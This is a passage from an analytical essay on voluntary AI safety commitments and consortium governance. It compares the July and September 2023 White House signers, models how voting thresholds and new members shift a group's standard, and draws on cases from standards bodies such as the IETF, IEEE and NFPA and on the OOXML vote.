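The companies also had less choice than the utilities about when to join. The White House coordinated the process and convened the first seven. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed at the time that those seven included most of the firms with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. The administration seems to have begun with the companies whose models worried it most, which were also the ones already doing much of what the commitments called for. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' existing business practices matched the commitments better. Lack of time is a poor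 explanation for the September signers' results, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring ended, though Apple had only five.

Another explanation is that the commitments were a poor fit for the later companies. Averaging the indicator scores separately for each group is one way to test this.

| Commitment | July signers | September signers |
|---|---|---|
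| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 38% |
| Securing model weights | 38% | 13% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |

Some later signers may have scored lower because the commitment on model weights fit them poorly. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the opposite effect, since companies that made no audio or image models generally got full credit for it. Removing both commitments widens the gap between the groups from about 24 points to 28, so these two mismatches don't explain the gap.

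The gap in the row on rewarding outsiders is harder to excuse, because any company that sells AI systems can offer payments or prizes to people who find flaws in them. All seven July signers had met at least one of the two indicators, but Adobe was the only September signer that had. Salesforce ran such a scheme for its software but didn't specify that it covered its AI systems, so it got no credit. This gap is the best sign in the data that some later signers did less than they could have.

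The scores reflect what companies published. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to tell the public how they were meeting their commitments, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. Without an earlier baseline, the scores also can't show whether signing changed what any company did.

The safety commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 allow a rougher comparison. Wang and colleagues list 16 original signers, and four more companies signed later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published the safety framework they had promised. Those eight included two of the later signers, MiniMax and 01.ai, so at most six were original signers. The later group looks worse, but four companies are far too few to establish a pattern.

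### What the later companies signed

The September signers also agreed to a different definition of which models count. Most of the wording in their commitments is identical to July's, and the law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), described them as mirroring the July commitments.

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers models more powerful than the current industry frontier, which it illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. Its September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

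The argument that this tightened the commitments rests almost entirely on logic. A company's best model is normally no better than the industry's best, so a new model that beats the industry's best also beats its maker's previous best. At any given date, the September definition therefore covers every model that the July definition covers, and for a company behind the frontier it covers more.

Under the July text, outsiders can judge a new model by comparing it with GPT-4. The September text instead uses the best model the company has produced, and doesn't require the company to have released it. A developer with a powerful model in private use could therefore argue that a weaker public release falls outside the commitments. This probably mattered little for the eight companies that signed in September 2023, but it would matter a great deal if a leading developer adopted the same wording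 today. The September definition is also unclear for a company that has never produced its own model.

Neither text defines "current", which may matter more than the difference between them. If it means current at signing, the July commitments cover any later model that beats the best model of mid-2023, including many that are now unremarkable. If it means current at release, they cover only models that beat all existing ones.

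Other changes in September did loosen the obligations. Under the July text, companies are to give significant attention in red-teaming to a list of dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The September text adds "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier is sensible for an image generator, but it also lets the company decide what is relevant. The new text also makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Companies write their own contracts, so one that had promised a customer confidentiality could cite that promise as a reason not to share a warning. A new passage in the introduction adds that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their roles in AI development.

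The September signers accepted somewhat less strict commitments that covered a wider range of models. For companies behind the frontier, the wider coverage probably outweighs the loss of strictness, because many of the commitments wouldn't have applied to their next models at all under the July definition.

The founders' terms seem to have stayed the same. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's published copy of the commitments, has the July definition, and the September text contains no statement that it replaces the earlier one. In a consortium with a single set of rules, softening them for newcomers would also soften them for the founders.

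## How new members change what a group will vote for

New members that want weaker rules need enough votes to pass them. How many votes they need depends on the voting threshold (the share of votes a proposal needs to pass) and on whether the group wrote its rules before or after they joined.

### Nine firms and one standard

Suppose a consortium has one standard that binds every member equally, and a single number measures its stringency. Each firm votes for any small step towards its preferred level. Five founders prefer 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Four firms that may join later prefer 4, 4, 3 and 2.

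If the five founders write the standard alone, they start from nothing and raise it step by step. Under majority rule, each step needs three votes. Three founders will go as high as 7 but only two will go to 8, so the standard stops at 7. Under a two-thirds rule, each step needs four votes, and the standard stops at 6 because only three founders will go higher. Under unanimity, it stops at 5 because one founder prefers that level.

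If all nine firms write the standard together, a majority is five votes. All five founders will accept a standard of 5, but only four will accept a higher one, so the standard is 5. If the rule is two thirds, six votes are needed. Seven firms will accept 4, but only five will accept anything higher, so the standard is 4. Under unanimity, it is 2.

Now suppose the founders write the standard first and then admit the other four. Under majority rule the standard begins at 7. Six of the nine members want less than that, so it drops to 6. Five want less than 6, so it drops to 5, and it stays there because only four want less. With a two-thirds threshold the standard begins at 6 and stays there, because five members want less but a cut needs six votes. Under unanimity the standard begins at 5, and any founder can block a cut.

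| Voting threshold | Founders alone | All nine, from nothing | Founders first, then all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unanimity | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Under majority rule, the nine firms end up with the same standard whether it is written before or after recruiting. Under the higher thresholds, the order changes the result by two or three points. A high threshold makes every change difficult, which keeps a new standard low but protects an existing one. With a two-thirds threshold, the nine firms can't agree to change any standard between 4 and 6. Under unanimity, they can't change any standard between 2 and 9, so the result depends almost entirely on the standard they start with.

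Founders that want a strict standard would therefore do best to adopt it by majority, at 7, and require unanimity for any later change. The standard would then stay at 7 however many firms joined. The founders that prefer 6 and 5 have good reason to resist this plan, since it would lock in a standard they already think too strict. An expiry date makes the standard easier to weaken. If the standard lapses unless members renew it, the nine firms start again with no standard, and a two-thirds threshold gives them 4 instead of 6.

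A two-thirds threshold also protects the founders' standard only until the group reaches a certain size. Four founders want at least 6, and they can block a cut as long as they hold more than a third of the votes. When a seventh newcomer that wants less than 6 joins, eight of the twelve members favor a cut, exactly two thirds. If the Open Secure AI Alliance gave each member one vote and required two thirds for changes, its roughly two dozen founders could have blocked changes by voting together until the membership reached 72, a size it passed in its first eight days.

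By the same arithmetic, new members can also raise the standard. If the four newcomers all preferred 9, the standard would rise from 7 to 9 under majority rule and from 6 to 8 under a two-thirds threshold. The example uses lenient newcomers because the limited evidence on late joiners suggests they are more lenient.

The assumption that firms vote on small steps matters most when a group starts from nothing. Suppose a founder offers all nine firms a finished text at 7 and convinces them that the only alternative is no standard. If firms care only about how far the result is from what they prefer, the two that prefer 4 will accept, because 7 is closer to 4 than 0 is. The text passes with seven votes, and the resulting standard of 7 is well above the 4 that the same firms would reach step by step under a two-thirds threshold. But if the other firms expect a milder text to follow, they will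 vote this one down and wait.

### What the protection costs

A threshold that blocks cuts also blocks increases. Suppose a serious accident persuades every firm to want a standard two points higher than before.

| Voting threshold | Nine members before the accident | Nine members after it | Founders after it, had they stayed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 6 | 8 |
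| Unanimity | 5 | 5 | 7 |

After the accident, the majority-rule group has the strictest standard of the three enlarged groups, even though its standard fell when it grew. The other two groups can't raise their standards in response. Under the two-thirds rule, five members want a standard of 7 but need a sixth vote. Under unanimity, the two most reluctant newcomers now want 5 and 4, so neither will agree to more than 5.

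After the accident, the standard is two points lower under every threshold than it would have been without the new members. Under majority rule, the loss is visible because the group voted at some point to weaken its text. Under the other two thresholds, the text never gets weaker, but the group misses an increase that the founders alone would have made. Someone who compared the standard just before and just after the newcomers joined would wrongly conclude that growth had done no harm. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* draws a similar distinction for trade agreements, arguing that an agreement may become less effective as it adds members later, even if starting with a large membership does no harm.

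A group can reduce this problem by making the standard easier to raise than to lower. Suppose a simple majority can raise it but lowering it takes two thirds. The founders start at 7, the newcomers get it down to 6, and after the accident the group raises it to 7. The standard ends up as high as it would under majority rule, and it falls less before the accident. But firms may hesitate to vote for an increase they can't easily undo, especially when nobody yet knows whether a safety measure works. Lenient firms may also refuse to join a group whose rules are hard to loosen.

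### When members see it coming

So far the founders have admitted newcomers without asking how the newcomers would vote. Founders that do ask may turn away firms they would otherwise welcome.

Suppose the nine firms decide everything by majority, and the four newcomers apply in pairs, starting with the two that prefer 4. Each pair admitted gives every member 1.5 points, because more firms share the costs and the group becomes better known. Each member also loses the square of the gap between the standard and the level it prefers, so a member with a gap of 2 loses 4 points. Admitting the first pair lowers the standard from 7 to 6, and admitting the second lowers it to 5. The founders' totals are as follows.

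| Founder's preferred standard | Five members, standard 7 | Seven members, standard 6 | Nine members, standard 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −4 | −7.5 | −13 |
| 8 | −1 | −2.5 | −6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 3 |

The founder that prefers 7 has the deciding vote on the first pair. It would gain half a point if the group stopped at seven members, but the founders that prefer 6 and 5 would then join the two newcomers in voting for the second pair, giving it four of seven votes. That would leave the founder that prefers 7 at −1, so it votes against the first pair if it cares enough about the future. The group then stays at five members, although three of them would prefer a group of seven.

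*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) analyses this problem in general terms. In one of its examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but the middle class would then have the power to move to full democracy, which the elite likes least. The elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy. The paper argues that people often resist useful changes because of the further changes that would follow. An arrangement can last even when enough people to overturn it prefer an alternative, as long as that alternative would not last.

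Their paper builds on *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999), which studies clubs whose members vote on admissions. Roberts assumes that possible members wait in a fixed queue and that those further back always have a stronger preference for a larger club. Each vote then goes the way the median member wants, meaning the one in the middle of the queue of current members. Each admission moves the middle back along the queue, so a club may vote to grow to a certain size and, once there, vote to grow again. Roberts proves that the club's size moves in one direction until it stops, without ever cycling.

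A club can stop at a size that its median member doesn't want. In an example from the paper, with convenient numbers filled in, a club has 13 members and its median member would prefer 12. But a club of 12 would have a different median member, who would prefer 10 and cut the club to that size. In each period, the median member of the 13-member club loses the square of the difference between the club's size and 12. That member loses 1 every period if the club stays at 13. If the club cuts to 12, the member loses nothing for one period and 4 in every period after that. The member will therefore vote to stay at 13 unless it values each period less than a quarter as much as the one before.

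Clubs that share the cost of something all members enjoy tend to want more members. Roberts explains that the median member already has its favorite policy, so a slight shift leaves it almost as well off, while another member to share the bill definitely saves it money. Much the same happens among the nine firms if they join one at a time. Under majority rule, the first newcomer changes nothing, because only three of the six members then want less than 7. The second lowers the standard to 6. A founder that judged each applicant separately might see no harm in admitting the first, and by the time the harm appeared, a different firm would have the deciding vote.

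Growth in such a club stops only when the median member fears what the next admission would lead to. Roberts finds that if an unexpected shock moves a club that wanted to grow off such a stopping point, the club resumes growing, whatever the shock was. A consortium that has stopped admitting firms for this reason could therefore start again after a surprise that has little to do with membership.

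The queue is a fairly good description of an industry in which careful firms join first and have the most to fear from growth. But Roberts assumes that everyone in the queue wants to join, which is a poor fit for the largest AI companies. They can often choose not to join a group, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did when the Open Secure AI Alliance launched.

Roberts suggests admitting members without votes, so that a group can benefit from growth without changing how it decides. In the example, the founders would keep their standard at 7 and gain 1.5 points from each pair. But firms that prefer 4 or less would have to meet a standard of 7 that they couldn't change, and they might well stay out. Roberts also points out that majority voting doesn't always produce good results, so existing members could sometimes gain from giving newcomers a vote.

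A higher threshold for changing the standard may work better. Suppose the founders adopt a standard of 7 by majority, require two thirds for any later change, and keep deciding admissions by majority. The standard stays at 7 when the first pair joins and drops only to 6 when the second does. The founder with the deciding vote ends up at 2 instead of −1, so it votes to admit all four. Protecting the standard from newcomers' votes can therefore make a group more willing to grow, a benefit that people tend to overlook when they see strict amendment rules as a barrier to recruitment.

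### Admitting the keenest first

Political scientists have argued about the same choice in international agreements, between breadth (how many states belong) and depth (how much each has to do). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) advised starting with the committed few. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* bases this advice on a model in which states vote on a single policy by a two-thirds majority. Gilligan illustrates the argument with eleven states, ranked from keenest to most reluctant, that vote by simple majority. If all eleven join, they adopt the policy that the sixth state prefers. If only the five keenest join, they adopt the one that the third prefers, which is considerably stricter.

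That comparison alone doesn't show that the smaller agreement is better, since it gets nothing from the other six states. The case for admitting states in stages is that the agreement can keep most of its depth while it grows. Staging may help even if nobody's preferences change. In the nine-firm example, a two-thirds threshold preserves the founders' standard of 6 after the other four join. With simple majority voting, only waiting for the newcomers to change their minds would help.

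Gilligan blames the trade-off on requiring members to adopt identical policies rather than on voting, because it also appears in a model by London, Slantchev and Stone that has no voting. In that model, a leading power asks every member to pay the same share of its national income to a common project. Small states won't pay as large a share as big ones, so the leader has to lower the share for everyone or leave some small states out.

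Gilligan's own model allows a different limit for each state. One state proposes which others to invite and how much each may pollute. If any invited state refuses, no treaty forms in that round, and a randomly chosen state makes the next proposal. Once they all accept, members monitor each other, and if one cheats, the rest return to their pre-treaty pollution levels for a set number of periods.

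In a numerical example with five states, the first four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit 2. The first state makes the proposal.

| State | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| First (the proposer) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0.11 each | 0.33 each |
| Fifth | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant fifth state cuts total pollution by 37%. That state gets a generous limit, but the others value even its modest cut highly, so the proposer can demand deeper cuts from them in return. Only the proposer pollutes more than it would in the smaller treaty, and only slightly. Gilligan argues that a reluctant state wants to keep polluting but doesn't want its neighbours to pollute, so relaxing their limits doesn't persuade it to join.

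The result depends heavily on the rule that every state must accept the agreement before it takes effect. In the example, the fifth state would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It signs only because the others won't go ahead without it. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, and real treaties usually come into force once a substantial number of states ratify them. An AI company that turns down an invitation can also expect the others to go ahead. Letting members take on different obligations therefore removes one reason to exclude a reluctant firm without giving that firm a reason to join.

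Gilligan also accepts that some agreements need a single policy, and these face a real trade-off between breadth and depth. States that share a currency have a single money supply, and European governments discussed letting a committed core go first. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, which started a trade dispute with the United States. As the European Union grew, its members moved in some areas from identical rules to recognising each other's rules, and Gilligan suggests this may have been a way around the trade-off.

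A consortium with one standard for all its members is more like the common tariff than the pollution treaty. But it has an important advantage over the tariff because a safety standard is normally a minimum. The founder that prefers 9 can keep working at 9 after the group votes for 5, so the strictest firms need not lower their own practice when the group weakens its standard. Whether they do depends on whether they can exceed the minimum and still compete.

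### Where firms differ from states

Competition is the main reason to be careful about applying Gilligan's result to companies. In Gilligan's model, how much a state would like to pollute doesn't depend on what other states do, but an AI company's preferred level of caution probably does depend on its rivals. If one developer tests an AI model for three months and another is allowed to release after three weeks, the first could lose customers, and its managers will come under pressure to ask for the shorter period too. Giving a reluctant firm a lighter obligation may then change what the committed firms want, and so how they next vote on the standard.

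Punishing members who cheat is another problem. Gilligan's treaty holds together because members respond to cheating by returning to their old behaviour for a while, which also hurts the members doing the punishing. The equivalent for AI companies would be for all the other members to drop their safeguards because one had done so. That would be so reckless that a firm thinking of cheating might not believe the threat.

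In other ways, firms are easier than states to hold to an agreement. Gilligan notes that a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law, while a state that loses a vote in an international body can refuse to sign. A firm can also refuse to join a consortium, but its government could turn the consortium's standard into law. The more likely that seems, the less a firm gains by staying out, and the more reason it has to join early and vote for rules it can accept. The prospect of legislation may therefore bring in new members that want a weaker standard.

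Firms outside a consortium also don't benefit from its good reputation, whereas a state outside the pollution treaty in Gilligan's model gets the same cleaner water as members do. Gilligan expects the argument to also hold for agreements that can withhold benefits from outsiders, but did not model such agreements. If membership is valuable enough, a lenient firm may accept a strict standard even without getting a vote, which makes admitting members without votes more realistic for a consortium than for a treaty.

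However, the set of possible members is less stable for an AI safety consortium than for a regional environmental agreement. Only the states on the Black Sea coast need to join an agreement to clean up the sea, so the possible members are known in advance. New AI developers keep appearing, and an existing one can change its position on safety when it gets a new chief executive or falls behind its rivals. Founders that choose a voting threshold to suit the firms they expect to admit may find that they have locked in a standard against changes sought by quite different firms.

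## Delay, deadlock and packed votes in standards bodies

A count of votes doesn't capture how firms stall until the other side gives in or recruit people to vote on a single question. Technical standards bodies have decades of experience with both tactics. Most of their standards concern whether products work together rather than safety, so these bodies are a better guide to how groups reach decisions than to how strict those decisions are.

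### Eight extra months at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that run the internet. Its early members were mainly academic and government researchers, but companies joined in large numbers once the internet became a business. The private sector supplied about half of the participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether this change slowed the group's decisions.

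Simcoe begins with a model of how a committee bargains. Each member sponsors one design, and the committee can adopt only one. In every round, the members pay the cost of taking part and try to improve their designs. The member with the best design then makes the others an offer, which may include concessions such as cheaper patent licences. If everyone accepts, the design becomes the standard. If anyone refuses, the committee starts another round.

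Some of this waiting is useful because the designs keep improving. The committee waits too long only if winning brings a private benefit, such as royalties or a head start on competitors, and the winner cannot efficiently share that benefit with the losers through concessions. A losing member will then refuse a design that is good enough for the group, because its own design may be the best in the next round.

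Refusals can also lead to a better standard, though a later one, because the committee turns down designs it would otherwise have accepted. Simcoe adds that the wait may bring little improvement if members settle their differences by cramming everyone's demands into the design.

To test the model, Simcoe had to separate delays caused by disputes from ordinary delays, such as those caused by a slow chair or a complicated technology. The IETF endorses some of its documents as standards and publishes others only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same committee, but firms have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents to measure ordinary delays. Simcoe measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, which is the share of company domains among the email addresses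 on a committee's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared.

For each extra percentage point of company participation, standards took 7.8 days longer (standard error 1.9), beyond any change for unendorsed documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points between 1993 and 2003, which corresponds to about 234 extra days, when the average standard took 774 days.

The estimate varies with the method. It falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares only documents from the same committee, and to 4.2 when he looks at standards without the comparison group. It rises to 12.3 when he corrects for drafts that began as standards but ended up unendorsed, perhaps because they met fierce opposition. He inferred which drafts were originally meant as standards from how often their first versions used words like "must" and "shall". All of the estimates are positive, but the eight months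 could easily be four or twelve.

Other results also suggest that conflicts of interest caused the delay. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications that people use, where innovation was fastest and companies had products to protect. The gap between standards and unendorsed documents was also about five months wider when an author came from a university or non-profit. Simcoe argues that such authors have little to trade, because they work on only one or two standards and can't offer a company a favour elsewhere. This difference shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant in the comparison within committees. Still, inviting universities and charities to balance the companies in a consortium may not make agreement easier.

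The study measures who joined rather than how many. It compares standards with unendorsed documents, which removes any delay that affected both, including queues that growth itself may have caused. Standards took 49 days longer each year and unendorsed documents took 31 days longer, so well over half of the slowdown also affected documents that people had little reason to fight over. The number of committees receiving new drafts rose from 35 in 1993 to 100 in 2001. The growing workload may explain part of the shared slowdown, but Simcoe didn't test this.

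In the model, adding members can make delays longer or shorter. In a very large committee, the delay approaches the ideal because each member has so little chance of winning that holding out isn't worthwhile. But Simcoe notes that large committees often divide into a few coalitions of roughly equal strength. A coalition has more reason to hold out, because it is much more likely to win than a single member.

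Some evidence suggests that the delays improved the standards. Earlier drafts of the paper found that standards that took longer also received more citations, while unendorsed documents showed no such pattern. But important standards may attract both more arguments and more citations. Citations also don't measure how strict a standard is, and an eight-month wait does more harm when the document is a safety rule and the danger is growing.

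### Waiting for the other side to give in

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a simpler contest between two sponsors that can neither compromise nor pay each other. Each knows the quality of its own design but not of its rival's. Both hold out until one concedes. The sponsor with the better design has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and its design wins. The delay grows with the gap between what the winner and the loser earn from the standard.

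The delay can outweigh the benefit of choosing the better design. Suppose each design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Adopting the better design immediately would give an average quality of 0.67, and tossing a coin would give 0.50. If the winner earns twice as much as the loser, Farrell and Simcoe's formula for the delay implies that the contest gives 0.53 after allowing for lost time. If the winner earns three times as much, the contest gives 0.46, and the members would do better to toss a coin.

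A neutral party can improve on both methods by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random if neither side has conceded. It doesn't need to know which design is better. Farrell and Simcoe suggest three candidates: a government agency that sets a deadline but accepts any agreement reached before then, a member with the deciding vote and no stake in the outcome, or a customer big enough to settle the matter by buying one design. They also recommend rules that narrow the gap between winning and losing, such as requirements to license patents cheaply.

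All of this assumes that both sponsors would rather have either design than no standard. That is usually true of a plug or a file format, but a firm that dislikes a safety rule may want no rule at all, and it gets that for as long as the argument lasts. How long it holds out then depends on how much it dislikes the rule, not on how good its alternative is. A deadline helps only if missing it leads to something the firm likes even less, such as a government rule.

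### A group that could agree only to disband

The IEEE's 802.15.3a group spent years in a contest over a standard for ultrawideband, a fast, short-range radio link between devices. By November 2003, it had eliminated nearly two dozen proposals, leaving one from an alliance led by Intel and one from a group led by Motorola. The members, who voted as individuals, preferred the Intel group's design by 89 to 65. Confirming it required 75% of the votes, but it received 58%, with 96 in favour and 69 against.

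*Albuquerque Meeting Minutes* (Miller, 2003) records the opponents' reasons. Many said the design would interfere too much with other people's radio equipment and might break American regulations. Others wanted firmer promises of free patent licences. At least three used identical wording in part of their explanations, so some had probably coordinated. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ultrawide Gap on Ultrawideband*, the Intel group accused Motorola of stalling until its own chips were on the market.

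Both sides may have been right. The objection was serious because interference harms people who had no say in the design, much as an unsafe AI system might. It also served the interests of any company with a competing chip to sell. Members of an AI consortium would have the same trouble telling whether a company was refusing on principle or for profit, and a high voting threshold protects both kinds of refusal equally.

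Recruiting more members was not a practical way to break the deadlock. The 75% threshold required three supporters for every opponent, so the Intel group needed 207 votes to overcome 69 opponents, 111 more than it had. Motorola's side could then have restored the deadlock by recruiting one person for every three that Intel's side brought in.

The group tried secret ballots instead. The chair, Bob Heile, gave block voting as a main reason (Wineinger, 2005, *Monterey Meeting Minutes*). A secret ballot makes it harder for an employer to check that its staff have voted as instructed, but it also prevents everyone else from seeing which companies are blocking a proposal. Some members objected to the secret ballots, and the group was still deadlocked a year later.

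The 802.15.3a group voted to disband on 19 January 2006, with 94.7% in favour, according to Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses, conflict moves to the market*. Heile (2006), in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, told IEEE that one alliance had been willing to accept a joint proposal, while the other refused and had enough votes to block progress. The two would instead compete in the market. Customers can settle a contest between two radio designs by buying one of them, but they are much less able to settle a dispute about safety testing, especially if an accident would mostly hurt other people. If a safety group disbands without agreeing on a rule, the members that wanted no rule get the outcome they preferred.

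### Four votes in a meeting of 784

A simple majority avoids this kind of deadlock but makes it much easier to win by recruiting new members. The best-known example concerns the electrical safety code of the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body whose members include manufacturers, insurers and firefighters. Many state and local governments adopt the code into law. In 1980 it allowed steel conduit, the pipe that encloses electrical wiring, and a manufacturer called Indian Head asked the association to allow plastic conduit too. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal then needed only a majority of the members at the annual meeting.

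Steel companies and their sales agents planned to pack a standards meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied Tube, the country's biggest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 people, and the steel interests together had 230 votes. A lawyer told the Court at the hearing that Allied's recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals, according to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*

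The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Without the steel companies' 230 votes, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164. Casebriefsco's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* puts the companies' spending on memberships, registration and expenses at over $100,000. That is about $435 a vote, which is little to spend on keeping a competitor out of a code that many governments adopt as law.

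The recruits kept the code stricter, on paper, than most of the other members at the meeting wanted. They had a safety argument, since people feared that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire. But the vote measured how many people the steel industry was willing to bring, so it didn't establish how dangerous the fumes were. New members can therefore distort a safety standard by making it too demanding as well as too lax.

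Indian Head sued Allied. A jury found that Allied had broken antitrust law, the trial judge set aside the verdict, and an appeals court reinstated it. In June 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for Indian Head, seven to two. Allied had kept to the letter of the association's rules, but the majority held that this was no defence. It reasoned that private standards can be expected to help competition only if the process for setting them guards against members that stand to gain from restricting competition.

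The ruling gives firms a reason not to pack a meeting, but its protection is slow and incomplete. The decision came eight years after the vote. Indian Head had grounds to sue because the steel companies had shut its product out of the market. If the recruits had instead voted to relax a safety rule for every manufacturer, there might have been no excluded competitor to sue, and the people at risk might never have heard about the vote.

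A simple attendance rule would have worked sooner. If only people who had attended an earlier meeting could vote, the new recruits could not have stopped the proposal from passing. The rule also disadvantages honest newcomers, since a company that joins because a proposal would affect it has to wait while others decide.

### Members who came for one ballot

Sweden's standards body, SIS, had no such waiting period in 2007, when Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of its Office programs, as an international standard. ISO's members are national standards bodies with one vote each. SIS left Sweden's vote to a working group that any organisation could join for 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500, according to Krantz in *Hijacked OOXML vote*.

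Twenty-three organisations joined the Swedish group late, some only the day before its vote on OOXML, and the group voted yes. At the listed price, all 23 seats would have cost less than $60,000. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that Microsoft blamed an employee who had emailed business partners without authority.

SIS cancelled the result because one participant seemed to have voted more than once. Its statement, which Techrights' *This Just in* (2007) reproduces, gives no other reason. The 23 late arrivals broke no rule, because they were separate companies and SIS allowed each participating organisation one vote. That rule stops a firm from sending 23 of its own employees to vote, but the firm can still invite 23 companies that depend on it for business.

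SC 34, the ISO committee for document formats, gained 23 new national members before the ballot on the OOXML format, and its number of voting members rose by 11. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (Jeremy, 2007) reports that almost all of the new members voted for the format, while most long-standing members voted against it and sent comments.

The newcomers did not win the first ballot. Approval required at least two thirds of the votes, and Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces the announcement that OOXML fell short. As in the example of the nine firms, a high threshold limited what new members could do. The ballot produced 3,500 comments, which covered just over 1,000 separate issues after duplicates were removed. A meeting in Geneva in February 2008 had a week to deal with them, and countries then had 30 days to change their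 votes. ISO (2008) announced in April that the format had enough support. The threshold therefore gave the objectors a hearing and delayed approval by about seven months, though a week was very little time for so many issues.

After the OOXML vote, the committee struggled to get enough ballots returned. Under its rules, a vote fails if more than half of the voting members don't take part. Abstaining counts as taking part, so members don't need an opinion to reply. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34 (2007) recorded a vote that failed this way on 7 September, on the minor question of whether to cooperate with an organisation called the XML Guild. Jeremy reports that every ballot between the OOXML vote and the end of October failed for lack of replies.

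A hypothetical committee with 30 voting members that usually gets 20 replies has enough for a valid ballot. If 11 more members join and never reply, those 20 replies come from fewer than half of the 41 members, and every ballot fails. The committee can then no longer update any of its standards, even though its original members reply as often as before.

The newcomers were only partly to blame. *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* discusses a ballot in which 12 of the silent members had supported OOXML and 9 had opposed it. The stall was also temporary, as the committee repeated the XML Guild vote, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 907* (2007) records its approval in November.

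A group can protect itself by taking the vote away from members that miss several ballots in a row and leaving them out when it calculates the quorum. Members can keep their vote by abstaining every time, but their abstentions still count toward the quorum. This matters for AI safety consortia because they will need to revise their rules often, and a member that joined for one vote, or for the publicity, can delay the next revision by not voting.

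### One vote per company, and what counts as a company

Attendance rules would have kept out the steel industry's recruits and Sweden's last-minute members, but are much less effective against a firm that can afford to keep sending people. In IEEE's 802.20 group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband, participants earned and kept their votes by attending meetings. Yet Qualcomm, a maker of wireless technology, held an estimated two thirds to three quarters of the votes, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*.

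Members from Intel and Motorola filed appeals alleging that consultants in the IEEE's 802.20 group were improperly voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* reports that the group's chair acknowledged being a Qualcomm consultant. Qualcomm, in turn, accused Intel and Motorola of stalling because the standard threatened mobile WiMAX, a competing technology, according to Fierce Network's *Editor's Corner*.

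IEEE had begun to investigate its 802.20 group. Mills (2006), in *Update on IEEE 802.20*, quotes a warning from May 2006 that participants had not fully disclosed whom they represented and that the group had "become dominated". On 8 June, IEEE suspended all of the group's work until October. Mills (2006), in *Status of 802.20*, attributes the suspension to a series of bitter appeals and early findings of poor transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities.

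In September IEEE replaced all of the group's officers and dissolved its balloting committees so that it could form new ones, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. It also told the committee that oversees its networking groups to watch for attempts at domination. According to the IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*, domination included deliberately blocking a standard as well as forcing one through. Seven of the committee's 18 members took no part in decisions about the group because they had conflicts of interest or had volunteered to step aside.

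The new disclosure rule required participants to name every person or organisation that directly or indirectly paid for their participation, along with any parent company. Anyone who refused lost the right to vote, and the IEEE 802 Executive Committee warned that a confidentiality contract was no excuse. The rule dealt with consultants who concealed their clients, but it did not limit how many voters a firm could pay for, and concerns about dominance continued.

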